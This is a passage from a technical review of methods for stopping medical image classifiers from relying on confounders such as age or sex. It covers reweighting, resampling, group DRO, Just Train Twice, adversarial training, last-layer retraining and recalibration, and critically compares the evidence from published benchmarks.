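A weight ω therefore has the same effect as moving the patient's score by log ω. In the cohort, the weights of 2.5 and 0.625 differ by log 4 = 1.39 on this scale, which is a lot when typical margins are around 2. But a network that classifies every training patient correctly can always reduce its loss further by scaling up all its scores. The margins then keep growing while the difference stays at 1.39, so it hardly matters by the time margins reach 100.

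For linear classifiers, the boundary between ill and healthy approaches the one whose smallest margin, adjusted for the overall size of the scores, is as large as possible. That boundary depends on where the patients lie, not on their weights. Repeating a patient doesn't change it either, because the copies all lie in the same place. Dropping patients can move the boundary, because those who determined it may be gone.

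Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this result formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Contextures* (2025) extends the result to weights that change during training, provided they eventually settle and none is zero. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a class of very wide networks, but adds that if several boundaries are equally good, the weights may influence which one training finds.

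Sagawa and colleagues explain why the final boundary often follows the shortcut. A large network can memorise any patient that its general rule gets wrong, and training tends to favour rules that require less memorising. In the example cohort, a rule based on age gets 200 patients wrong and one based on the subtle sign gets about 400 wrong, so the age rule requires less memorising. Weighting patients does not change these counts, and neither does repeating them, because the network needs to memorise each patient only once. After patients are dropped, the age rule gets 200 of the remaining 400 wrong and the sign rule gets about 160 wrong, so the sign rule now requires less memorising.

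They tested this on the celebrity hair-colour task from the gradient starvation experiments. With reweighting, the smallest network misclassified 26% of the worst-performing group, and the large ones misclassified more than 60%. A large network trained on only 3.4% of the images misclassified 15% of that group. Its average error was 11.1%, compared with 11.3% for the small reweighted network, so discarding most of the data did not raise the average error on this task.

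### When weights still work

Weights still affect what a network learns if training stops before it fits every patient. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on two digits with 100 images each and two with ten each. Without weights, it learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 and the two rare ones by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, distinctions between common classes are learned faster than those between rare classes by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance ratio. Weights remove this delay in the model, but training reaches the same final solution with or without them. The paper studied rare classes rather than confounders, but weights may also help with rare combinations of age and diagnosis.

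Developers of medical classifiers often stop training early. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to lose their effect on a language model that users normally train for three or four. Reweighting may therefore work well in a short training run and fail in a long one, so readers can learn little from a report that a developer "used reweighting" unless it also gives the length of training.

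An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights inside the network, also helps preserve the effect of reweighting because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton observed this, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same in a small replication. Dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not preserve the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. A drawback is that the L2 penalty's strength then determines how far the correction for age goes, although developers normally choose that strength for other reasons.

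The problem also shrinks when a classifier has few adjustable values relative to the number of patients, because it then cannot fit every patient perfectly. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights in this setting, which is common when developers retrain only the final layer. It also describes earlier work by Kini and colleagues, who overcame the fading in larger models by changing the error formula instead of multiplying each error by a weight.

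Repeating can fail in long training runs too. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by either repeating or weighting examples, and trained networks until they fit the training data almost perfectly. On two of their datasets, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose and then collapsed, ending no better than without balancing. They suspect that the networks memorised the few exceptions in the rarer class. They also tried dropping part of the larger class and repeating the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. This worked better than dropping, repeating or weighting alone on two of the three datasets they tested.

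### Group DRO

Fixed weights depend only on how common each combination is. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, also takes into account how badly the network performs on each. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train the network to minimise the largest of the groups' average errors:

minimise over networks: max over g of (average error in g)

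Here each g is a combination, such as younger ill patients. The algorithm gives every combination a weight q, all equal at the start. At each step, it measures the error on patients from a combination and updates

q_g ← q_g × e^(η × error in g)

where η sets the speed. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and then adjusts the network, with each patient's influence in proportion to q_g.

Suppose a network has learned only the prevalence in each age group. Its cross-entropy is −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the two common combinations and −log 0.2 = 1.61 for the two rare ones. If all four weights start at 0.25, one update with η = 1, which is far larger than usual, would change them to 0.1 for each common combination and 0.4 for each rare one. As the network stops relying on age, the losses become more equal and the weights stop changing.

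In this symmetrical cohort, group DRO should end with the same classifier as fixed weights. The two differ when one combination is harder to classify than the others. If glaucoma were subtler in younger eyes, younger ill patients would still have a high error with balanced prevalence, and group DRO would keep raising their weight. It would also keep raising the weight of a combination with many wrong diagnoses in its records, where the high error comes from the labels and extra weight cannot help.

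Group DRO also needs limits on training, such as a strong L2 penalty or early stopping. Without these, group DRO and ordinary training both fitted the training images perfectly on the hair-colour task, and both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst-performing group. With a strong L2 penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%.

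In a separate comparison with tuned settings, sampling equally from each combination reached 83.3% on the same task, and group DRO reached 88.9%. On a language task, equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. The researchers think equal sampling overemphasised one rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this because it reduces a group's relative weight once that group's error is low.

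### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires the developer to know each training patient's group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's mistakes to find the exceptions instead:

1. Train a first network in the ordinary way for a short time.
2. List the training patients it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network from the start, repeating the listed patients a chosen number of times.

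In the example cohort, a first network that had learned only age would misclassify exactly the 200 exceptions. Repeating them four times would give the same balanced set of 1,600 draws as before, without using anyone's recorded age. If the first network trained for too long, it would memorise the exceptions, and there would be no misclassified cases to repeat.

Across four image and language tasks, Just Train Twice raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training. This closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. The method still needs group labels for a smaller validation set, which developers use to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats.

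The method's main advantage, that it needs no confounder labels, is of limited value for age and sex, which hospitals nearly always record. It may be more useful for unrecorded confounders. The first network's mistakes also include patients with unusual disease or a wrong diagnosis, and the second network trains on them just as often as on the patients who don't fit the link between the confounder and the diagnosis.

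### Why resampling belongs inside the training data

Developers must divide patients into training and test sets before they resample. Suppose they included each of the cohort's 200 exceptions four times before splitting the 1,600 draws into five parts for cross-validation. About half of the draws in each test part would be exceptions, and over 99% of those would have at least one other copy in the training data. A network that had merely memorised these patients would appear to have overcome its dependence on age.

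Different images of one patient cause the same problem, so all of a patient's images should stay on the same side of the split. The toolkit by Tan and colleagues enforces this. In cross-validation, developers should also recalculate weights or propensity scores for each split, using only the training patients.

Dropping or matching patients before the split changes the population in the test set, though it does not create copies. A balanced test set is useful for measuring how much the classifier depends on age, but developers need to check predicted risks and false alarms on patients with the clinic's own age mix and disease prevalence. If they split the data first, they can run both tests, whatever they do to the training data.

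The validation set, which developers use to decide when to stop training, also has to stay separate. A small validation set can seriously limit methods that depend on early stopping, because they need a reliable estimate of accuracy for each combination. If a developer set aside 100 patients from the example cohort, about ten would be younger and ill, and one more correct diagnosis would raise the accuracy for that combination by about ten percentage points.

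## Comparative trials of rebalancing and other training methods

Resampling and reweighting change how much each patient counts in training. Several other methods leave the data unchanged and add a penalty to the training error for relying on age or sex. Few of these approaches have consistently outperformed the others in comparative trials, partly because the trials measure success differently.

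### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second network, the age predictor, which learns to estimate each patient's age from the embedding. The feature extractor, which produces the embedding, then learns to keep the diagnosis accurate while making those estimates worse.

In the version by Zhao and colleagues, r is the correlation between true and estimated age, and the feature extractor minimises

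diagnostic error + λr²

The age predictor is trained to make r² as large as possible, and λ sets the balance between accurate diagnosis and low r². Each round of training first improves the diagnosis, then improves the age predictor while the embedding stays fixed, and finally changes the embedding to lower r². Because the correlation uses age in years, developers don't need to divide patients into age groups.

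Zhao and colleagues tested the method on brain scans of 122 people with HIV, whose average age was 51, and 223 healthy controls, whose average age was 45. They trained the age predictor only on the controls, for two reasons. First, the people with HIV were older, so any sign of HIV in the embedding would help predict age across the whole dataset, even if it was unrelated to ageing. Penalising age prediction in everyone would therefore remove some of the disease signal, as erasure does when age and diagnosis are linked. Among the controls alone, diagnosis does not vary, so it cannot help predict age. Second, HIV appears to speed up brain ageing, so only the controls show normal ageing.

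In a subset of 122 patients and 122 controls of similar age, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 68.4% with ordinary training to 74.2% with adversarial training (P = 0.035). The ordinary network detected 36% of the younger people with HIV, and the adversarially trained network detected 63%. Some of that gain came from labelling more people ill. Judging by the balanced accuracies, false alarms in the age-matched subset rose from about 16% to 27% of controls. The adversarially trained network's embedding lost most of its information about normal ageing. A new age predictor trained on the embedding reached a correlation of 0.12 with true age in the controls, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary network.

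A second experiment supports training the age predictor on a single diagnostic group. The classifier had to recognise sex from brain scans of 674 adolescents. Stage of puberty was the confounder, because the girls were more mature. On adolescents matched for puberty, ordinary training gave a balanced accuracy of 87.3%. Adversarial training lowered this to 83.3% when the puberty predictor learned from everyone and to 84.3% when it learned only from girls, but raised it to 88.5% when it learned only from boys. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the full range of puberty, while few of the girls were at an early stage. A wide spread of the confounder within the chosen group therefore mattered more than using a single group. The healthy controls in the HIV study also varied more in age than the patients did.

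Zhao and colleagues warn that if every patient is older than every control, no method working from the data alone is guaranteed to remove the bias. This applies to adversarial training as well as reweighting.

### When removing group information can help

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that making an embedding independent of age or sex cannot improve predictions for patients like those in the training data. If age doesn't help predict disease beyond what the signs of disease already show, an ideal network would not encode it, so there is nothing to remove. If age does help, removing it discards information that would also have helped with the test patients. Any benefit must therefore come from a difference between the training and test data.

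The proof assumes that ordinary training encodes only what helps with the diagnosis. Real networks don't meet this assumption, since probes detected sex even in the embeddings of networks trained on balanced data. But the main conclusion agrees with the researchers' experiments, where adversarial training never clearly beat ordinary training on any of 11 combinations of medical dataset and patient attribute when the test patients resembled the training patients.

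They then introduced three kinds of bias into one patient group's data and tested on the original data, in 660 training runs. Adversarial training helped that group when the researchers had altered its images and the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when they had changed the group's prevalence, the kind of bias that makes age a confounder. When the groups were hard to recognise, it lowered accuracy in both groups. The experiments treated the original datasets as unbiased, which is doubtful for PAPILA, where nobody under 47 had confirmed glaucoma.

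Müller and Berens had better results when they planted a strong link between sex and pleural effusion, which 95% of their training images followed. They divided the embedding into one part for the diagnosis and another for sex, and penalised any statistical dependence between the two. They also tried rebalancing by repeating images from the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis. The best models used both methods and outperformed rebalancing alone, with a similar amount of computation. Their results may have been more favourable than those of Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues because of the rebalancing, the strength of the skew, or both.

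### The slope penalty

Kurian and colleagues developed a milder alternative that leaves information about age in the embedding. It builds on their finding that a network's errors rise or fall almost linearly with age after one pass through the training data. For each patient, let g be the size of the error, |p − y|, and let z be age rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method fits a straight line separately for ill and healthy patients in each batch:

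g ≈ α + βz

It then adds a penalty to the usual training error:

total error = cross-entropy + λ(C₁β₁² + C₀β₀²)

The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for ill and healthy patients. C measures how widely ages vary among those patients in the batch, so a batch of people of similar age has little influence. When estimating the slope, the method also gives less weight to patients whose errors lie far from the general trend.

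For an ill patient, g is 1 − p, and for a healthy one it is p. A slope of zero therefore means that predicted risk has no linear trend with age in either group. The penalty does not act on curved patterns, such as errors that are equally high in the youngest and oldest patients.

### Two chest X-ray tasks under three age shifts

Kurian and colleagues compared the slope penalty with ordinary training and four other methods: adversarial training, Just Train Twice, group DRO applied to ten-year age groups, and training on batches with an even spread of ages.

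The tasks were to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert and an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR. The researchers trained each network five times and tested it with no age shift, a moderate shift and a strong one. They describe the shifts as training on increasingly young patients and testing on increasingly old ones, but their sampling formula does the reverse. In the strong shift, the formula makes patients at one end of the age range about 3,000 times as likely to be selected as those at the other.

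The table shows the percentage change in the rate of positive predictions per decade of age, calculated separately for ill and healthy patients and then averaged. Lower values are better.

| Method | Effusion, no shift | Effusion, moderate | Effusion, strong | Enlarged heart, no shift | Enlarged heart, moderate | Enlarged heart, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.6 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 32.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
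| Uniform-age batches | 12.3 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 30.9 | 36.1 | 38.0 |
| Adversarial training | 11.8 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 21.7 | 31.0 | 32.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 11.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 | 30.3 |
| Group DRO | 12.5 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 35.9 |
| Slope penalty | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 23.5 |

The formula gives these figures as changes in odds, although Kurian and colleagues call them changes in true- and false-positive rates. An increase of 32% per decade roughly triples the odds of a positive prediction between ages 40 and 80 among people with the same diagnosis.

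Every method reduced the dependence on age when there was no shift. For enlarged hearts under the strong shift, adversarial training lost almost all of its advantage, while group DRO and uniform-age batches did worse than ordinary training. The slope penalty still reduced the dependence on age by more than a quarter. Averaged over the three shifts, it lowered the AUC by 0.003 for enlarged hearts and 0.002 for effusion, while Just Train Twice lowered it by 0.028 and 0.036.

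The comparison favours the slope penalty because the penalty and the score measure nearly the same thing, a trend with age calculated separately for ill and healthy patients. Kurian and colleagues also tuned the penalty's strength on validation data, but they do not describe tuning the other methods. The result shows that the penalty flattens the age trend with little loss of AUC, but not that the network became better at recognising disease in patients of a given age.

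### Why uniform-age batches may have failed

Uniform-age batches, like any weighting that depends only on age, leave the prevalence at each age unchanged. This may be why they failed for enlarged hearts, although Kurian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Balancing the number of patients in each age group can even make age a better predictor of the diagnosis. Suppose a training set has 900 younger patients with a prevalence of 20% and 100 older ones with a prevalence of 80%. The rule "older means ill" has an AUC of only 0.64, because so few patients are older. If every batch contains equal numbers of younger and older patients, with the same prevalence in each group, the rule's AUC rises to 0.80, so training rewards the use of age more than before.

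Just Train Twice had the best average of the four older methods on both tasks, which is consistent with this explanation. It repeats the examples misclassified by a network that relies on age, and this brings the prevalences closer together. Group DRO, which here used age groups without dividing them by diagnosis, has the same weakness as uniform-age batches.

Unchanged prevalence cannot be the whole explanation, because uniform-age batches reduced the dependence on age for effusion under all three shifts. Under a strong shift, the method may also have repeated the few patients of the rarest ages so often that the network memorised them. Balancing both age and diagnosis would help to separate these explanations.

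### Benchmarks across many datasets

A method that works on two datasets may fail on others, so some researchers have compared many methods on many datasets. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets using 11 methods, including resampling, group DRO and several kinds of adversarial training. They ranked the methods on each combination of dataset and patient attribute by the AUC in the worst-performing group, the gap in AUC between groups, and the overall AUC. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of these three measures.

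Zong and colleagues' statistical test could have missed a modest but real improvement, so the methods were not necessarily equally good. With the 20 combinations of dataset and attribute they list, a method would have to beat ordinary training by about 3.4 places on average, in a ranking of 11, for the difference to be statistically significant. Their resampling method also made each group appear equally often, which on its own does not balance prevalence.

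Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, reached a similar conclusion with newer methods and more careful tuning. Many of the specialised methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. They searched for the best settings for every method on each of seven image datasets, two of them medical, using over 10,000 hours on a high-end GPU. One of the medical datasets, HAM10000, contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions, which they divided into a younger and an older group. The table shows some of the results.

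| Method | AUC, all patients | AUC, worse age group | AUC gap | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 | 86.8 |
| Resampling | 0.878 | 0.848 | 0.035 | 91.8 |
| Bias mimicking | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.030 | 85.7 |
| Adversarial training | 0.867 | 0.817 | 0.062 | 93.3 |
| Group DRO | 0.877 | 0.840 | 0.050 | 90.9 |
| MCDP | 0.830 | 0.803 | 0.031 | 99.5 |

The last column is 100 if both age groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates. MCDP adds a penalty for differences between the groups' predictions. Bias mimicking resamples the data into subsets where malignant and benign lesions have the same mix of groups, which balances prevalence. It had the highest AUC in the worse-performing age group, two points above ordinary training, but one dataset is not enough to show that balancing prevalence was the reason.

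Improvements often failed to reappear in new patients from the same dataset. Tan, Hu and Zhang used validation data to classify each method's effect as helping both groups, helping one at the other's expense, or harming both. For resampling, the test results matched that classification on only three of the seven datasets. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and uses no information about patient groups, was the most consistent method, improving results for both groups on all seven.

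*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) also found that balanced sampling had little effect. With balanced sampling, the median AUC over 15 findings was 0.737 in the worst-performing age group, compared with 0.731 for ordinary training. In the worse-performing sex, it was 0.749, compared with 0.760.

### Tests at other hospitals

Removing a shortcut should matter most when a classifier moves to a hospital with different patients. Zong and colleagues tested this by training on one of two chest X-ray collections and testing on the other, and did the same with brain scans from MRI scanners of two different strengths. Again, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. Some methods that had ranked above ordinary training on the original data ranked below it on the new data.

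Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used six training methods to train 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. The models covered three diseases and a "no finding" label. They also tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each disease, they measured how much the share of missed cases differed between groups. For age, they compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 to 100.

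On the Boston data, ordinary training produced a gap of 20 percentage points between age groups in the rate of missed enlarged hearts. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with a similar overall AUC, and resampling reduced the gaps in some settings. These improvements did not reliably carry over to the other collections. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three. For effusion and age it was 0.98, so a model that treated age groups similarly in Boston also did so elsewhere. The failures are a reason to test each classifier at the new hospital, but they do not show that corrections for age generally fail to transfer.

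The gap at a new hospital depends on the original gap and on how much each group's error rate changes:

new gap = old gap + change in group A − change in group B

In one example, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled ill men and women as having no finding at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about three points. Equalising error rates at the hospital where the model was trained cannot prevent such a gap at another hospital.

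Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing any data from the new hospital. Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston worked less well than choosing one whose embedding contained little information about the patients' age, sex or race. Of the training methods, adversarial training had the smallest average gap outside Boston, across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. They report a P value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for its advantage over ordinary training. A rank test on 42 results per method cannot produce a value that small, so the test probably treated 1,000 resamples of those results as separate observations. The average still favours adversarial training, but the evidence is much weaker than the P value suggests.

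### How the choice of metric affects the result

Zong and colleagues found no clear benefit from adversarial training, but Yang and colleagues found that it performed best in a separate trial. One likely reason for the difference is that Zong's team mainly compared AUCs within patient groups, while Yang's team compared missed cases at a decision threshold.

The AUC within one age group is unaffected by an age term that raises or lowers every score in that group by the same amount. In the example cohort, the ideal classifier trained on the original data has an AUC of 0.64 in both age groups, and so does a classifier that ignores age because it was trained on balanced data. But at a threshold of 50%, the classifier trained on the original data detects over 99% of glaucoma cases in older patients and under 1% in younger ones. Balancing would remove that difference without changing either AUC.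 The benchmark's results therefore do not show that rebalancing fails to reduce dependence on age.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports the same contrast in real data. It compared racial groups within one hospital using 117 chest X-ray models. At a shared threshold, the groups differed significantly in false alarms, but their AUCs did not differ significantly in any model. The study suggests checking the threshold for each group and hospital before attributing the difference to the model.

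Measuring only the gap between groups can be misleading, because a model can close the gap by performing badly for everyone. On the skin lesions, MCDP had by far the best equalised-odds score in the table but the lowest AUC in both AUC columns. In the chest X-ray comparison with 15 findings, one method that edits images to hide age and sex had an AUC gap of only 0.019 between age groups, but its AUC in the worst group was 0.490, no better than guessing. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compared models that write X-ray reports, and the one with the smallest differences by age and race scored 16.1 for report quality, compared with 34.3 for the study's own model.

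Equalising error rates can also make predicted risks less accurate. Among Yang and colleagues' "no finding" models, those with smaller age gaps in error rates tended to have larger age gaps in calibration (how closely predicted risk matches observed risk), with a correlation of R = −0.85 between the two gaps.

### How tuning affects the result

Researchers often tune their own method but run competing methods with standard settings. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) proposes training a "teacher" network on a small, carefully balanced subset of the data. A "student" network then trains on a large, biased dataset while imitating the teacher's predictions at several layers. The paper compares this method with group DRO and Just Train Twice, both run on default settings. Both depend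 heavily on their settings, so the defaults may understate how well they can perform.

Ordinary training, the baseline, needs tuning too. Tan, Hu and Zhang found that the choice of optimiser, its step size and the network's starting values affected both accuracy and the differences between groups. A new method can therefore appear to reduce bias if its developers tuned these choices only for that method.

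The rule for choosing among trained models also matters. Zong and colleagues trained ordinary networks with many settings and compared three selection rules. One rule considered only the networks where no group's AUC could be raised without lowering another's, and chose the one with the highest AUC in its worst-performing group. This rule had an average rank of about 1.5 out of three for worst-group AUC on the test data, significantly better than the rank of about 2.5 for choosing by overall performance, and it did not significantly lower overall AUC. If a trial selects models trained with a new method by worst-group AUC but ordinarily trained models by overall AUC, the new method could therefore look better because of the selection rule rather than the training.

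## Correcting the final layer instead of the embedding

Most of the methods in these trials retrain the whole network. That may be unnecessary if the embedding already contains the signs of disease and the final layer gives too much weight to age or sex. A developer could then keep the embedding and correct only the final layer, which takes much less compute and works with a frozen foundation model.

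### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method of this kind called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the data as collected.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every combination of group and label.

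The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so its predictions can depend on only part of the embedding. On the celebrity hair-colour task, where sex is the shortcut, the method raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Group DRO reached 88.9% in the worst-performing group, but the new method needs group labels only for the held-out set.

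Kirichenko and colleagues also checked whether the real features survive ordinary training. They trained a network to tell land birds from water birds using images in which the background always matched the bird. When bird and background conflicted, the network classified only 38% of the worst-performing group correctly. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, it classified at least 94% of each type of bird correctly. The network had been pretrained on everyday photographs, so it may already have been able to recognise birds before this training.

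Networks without that head start gave similar results, with one exception. In one task, each image showed a handwritten digit above a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the vehicle in every training image, a new final layer could not reliably identify the vehicle from the embedding. When 1% of the training images broke this pattern, a new final layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits.

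### Why the new layer needs balanced data

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that group DRO also works mainly by improving the final layer. On the bird task, accuracy in the worst-performing group was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new final layers, the two networks reached 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively.

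Retraining the final layer does not help by itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out data used for retraining were as skewed as the training data. The theory predicts this, because a final layer retrained on more patients like those in the example cohort would learn the same age term.

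Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, tried a similar approach on chest X-rays. They froze the embedding and replaced the final layer with a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. This reduced performance gaps by sex, age and race, often as much as retraining the whole network did. However, their performance measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, tends to rise with prevalence, and all four findings they studied were more common in the older group. So a smaller age gap on this measure does not necessarily mean the diagnosis depends less on age.

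### Recalibrating every group to one prevalence

Kina and Petersen leave even the final layer unchanged and correct only the predicted probabilities. They start from the premise that ordinary training tends to calibrate each group to its own prevalence, which makes the predicted risks wrong wherever those prevalences differ.

The correction converts each probability to what it would be if every group had the same prevalence:

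r′ = (π\*/π) r / [(π\*/π) r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r)]

Here r is the original probability, π is the prevalence in the patient's group and π\* is the common prevalence. In log odds, this is a simple shift:

log [r′/(1 − r′)] = log [r/(1 − r)] − log [π/(1 − π)] + log [π\*/(1 − π\*)]

In the earlier example, the same doubtful optic disc meant a risk of 89% for an older patient and 33% for a younger one. With a common prevalence of 50%, the formula divides the older patient's odds by four and multiplies the younger patient's by four. Both then have odds of 2 to 1, or a risk of 67%.

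Every patient in a group gets the same shift, so the ranking of patients within the group and the AUC within it don't change. Only comparisons between groups change. In the cohort, the ideal classifier's AUC for younger ill patients against older healthy ones rises from about 0.0002 to 0.64, the same as within each age group. For older ill patients against younger healthy ones, it falls from almost 1 to 0.64. The choice of π\* affects the predicted risks but not the rankings.

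The formula works only if the original probabilities are calibrated within each recorded group, which may not be true of a network that has to infer age from a photograph. If such a network assigned a patient only a 90% probability of being older and a 74% risk of disease, the full correction would reduce that risk to 42%, when it should be 50%. Kina and Petersen avoid this problem by fitting a calibration curve to each group's validation data, weighting ill and healthy patients equally. The curves preserve the order of patients within each group as long as they always rise.

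### Results for chest drains and collapsed lungs

Kina and Petersen tested the correction on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest drain as the shortcut. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and apparently 75% of the others did not. The table shows AUCs for a standard image network on two datasets, CheXpert and SIIM-ACR, and for two frozen foundation models on CheXpert. The "fit" columns cover ill patients with a drain and healthy patients without one. The "exceptions" columns cover ill patients without a drain and healthy patients with one.

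| Classifier | Fit, before | Exceptions, before | Fit, after | Exceptions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Standard network, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.893 | 0.731 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

The correction raised the standard network's average of the two AUCs on CheXpert from 0.61 to 0.73. It used only the network's existing score and whether the patient had a drain, so the score must already have contained information about the collapsed lung. This is strong evidence that the network had learned signs of the disease and that the drain outweighed them.

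Even a well-trained classifier can have an AUC as low as 0.226 on exceptions. Suppose signs of disease alone give an AUC of 0.73 and follow the same normal model as the sign in the example cohort. With this skew, an ideal classifier that could always recognise a drain would have an AUC of 0.99 on patients who fit the pattern and 0.12 on exceptions.

Recalibration also did better than deep feature reweighting. On CheXpert, reweighting gave the standard network an AUC of 0.806 on patients who fit the pattern and 0.452 on exceptions, possibly because it had too little data. The validation set had 577 images, and a balanced subset could contain at most 288 of them, which is few for training a new classifier on a large embedding. A calibration curve needs less data because it has only a few adjustable values.

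The results do not show whether the skew also damaged the embedding, because Kina and Petersen did not report a score for a network trained on balanced data. Such a network might have scored well above 0.73.

### Limits of recalibration for age and sex

Each test set had only 100 images, or 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.87 for an AUC of 0.73. The rise from 0.226 is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table could be. For example, exceptions ended up with higher AUCs than patients who fit the pattern in both foundation models, so the correction seems to have gone too far, but this could be chance. For CheXpert, a separate network supplied most of the drain labels, and the researchers kept only the images with the highest-confidence labels, so drains may be harder to identify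 in ordinary X-rays.

The method also requires knowing each new patient's group. This is a serious obstacle for drains, which someone would have to record, but hospitals usually know a patient's age and sex.

Because age is continuous, a single correction for everyone aged 60 or over could still leave an 85-year-old with a higher score than a 62-year-old with the same signs of disease. A developer could instead subtract from each patient's score the log odds that a demographic-only baseline predicts for their exact age and sex. This would not work for an age group with no ill patients, such as people under 47 in PAPILA, because their log odds would be minus infinity.

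Equalising prevalence, like matching, discards real differences in risk. That matters more for age than for a drain, because a drain is little help in predicting risk in someone who has not yet been diagnosed.

### Evidence that the embedding is also at fault

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, by Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), applied deep feature reweighting to images of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant images for retraining and testing. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%. The average of the two rose only from 79% to 82%, so most of the gain on malignant lesions came from labelling more lesions malignant.

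Le and colleagues also examined which parts of the image affected individual numbers in the embedding. Some numbers that the new final layer still used responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. A final layer cannot separate the two signals within a single number, although it may be able to cancel the patch's effect using other numbers. This evidence comes from a few example images.

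The theory in *Freeze then Train*, by Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), suggests that the embedding is most at risk when the signs of disease are subtle. In their model, each feature has some noise, which loosens its link to the label. In the solution with the lowest training error, the share of the weight that goes to the real feature is

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

where η_c and η_s are the standard deviations of the noise in the real feature and the shortcut. If the real feature has twice as much noise, it gets only 20% of the weight. The embedding in this model is too small to hold every feature separately, so it mixes them. A new final layer can strengthen the real feature, but it then amplifies what remains of the shortcut as well. In their experiments, when the real feature had more noise than the shortcut, training left the embedding less useful than before.

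The bird task is an easy case by this standard, because the bird always determines the label and the background predicts the wrong label 5% of the time. The example cohort is closer to the hard case, since age predicts glaucoma much better than the subtle sign does. Success on the bird task is therefore weak evidence that a trained network still represents subtle signs of disease.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that a new final layer rarely helped when chest drains confounded the detection of collapsed lungs, which seems to contradict Kina and Petersen. The difference may come from the measurement, since Izmailov and colleagues compared healthy patients with ill patients who had no drain. Most of the healthy patients presumably had no drain either, so the comparison was mainly among patients without drains, and removing the drain's effect would hardly change the result.

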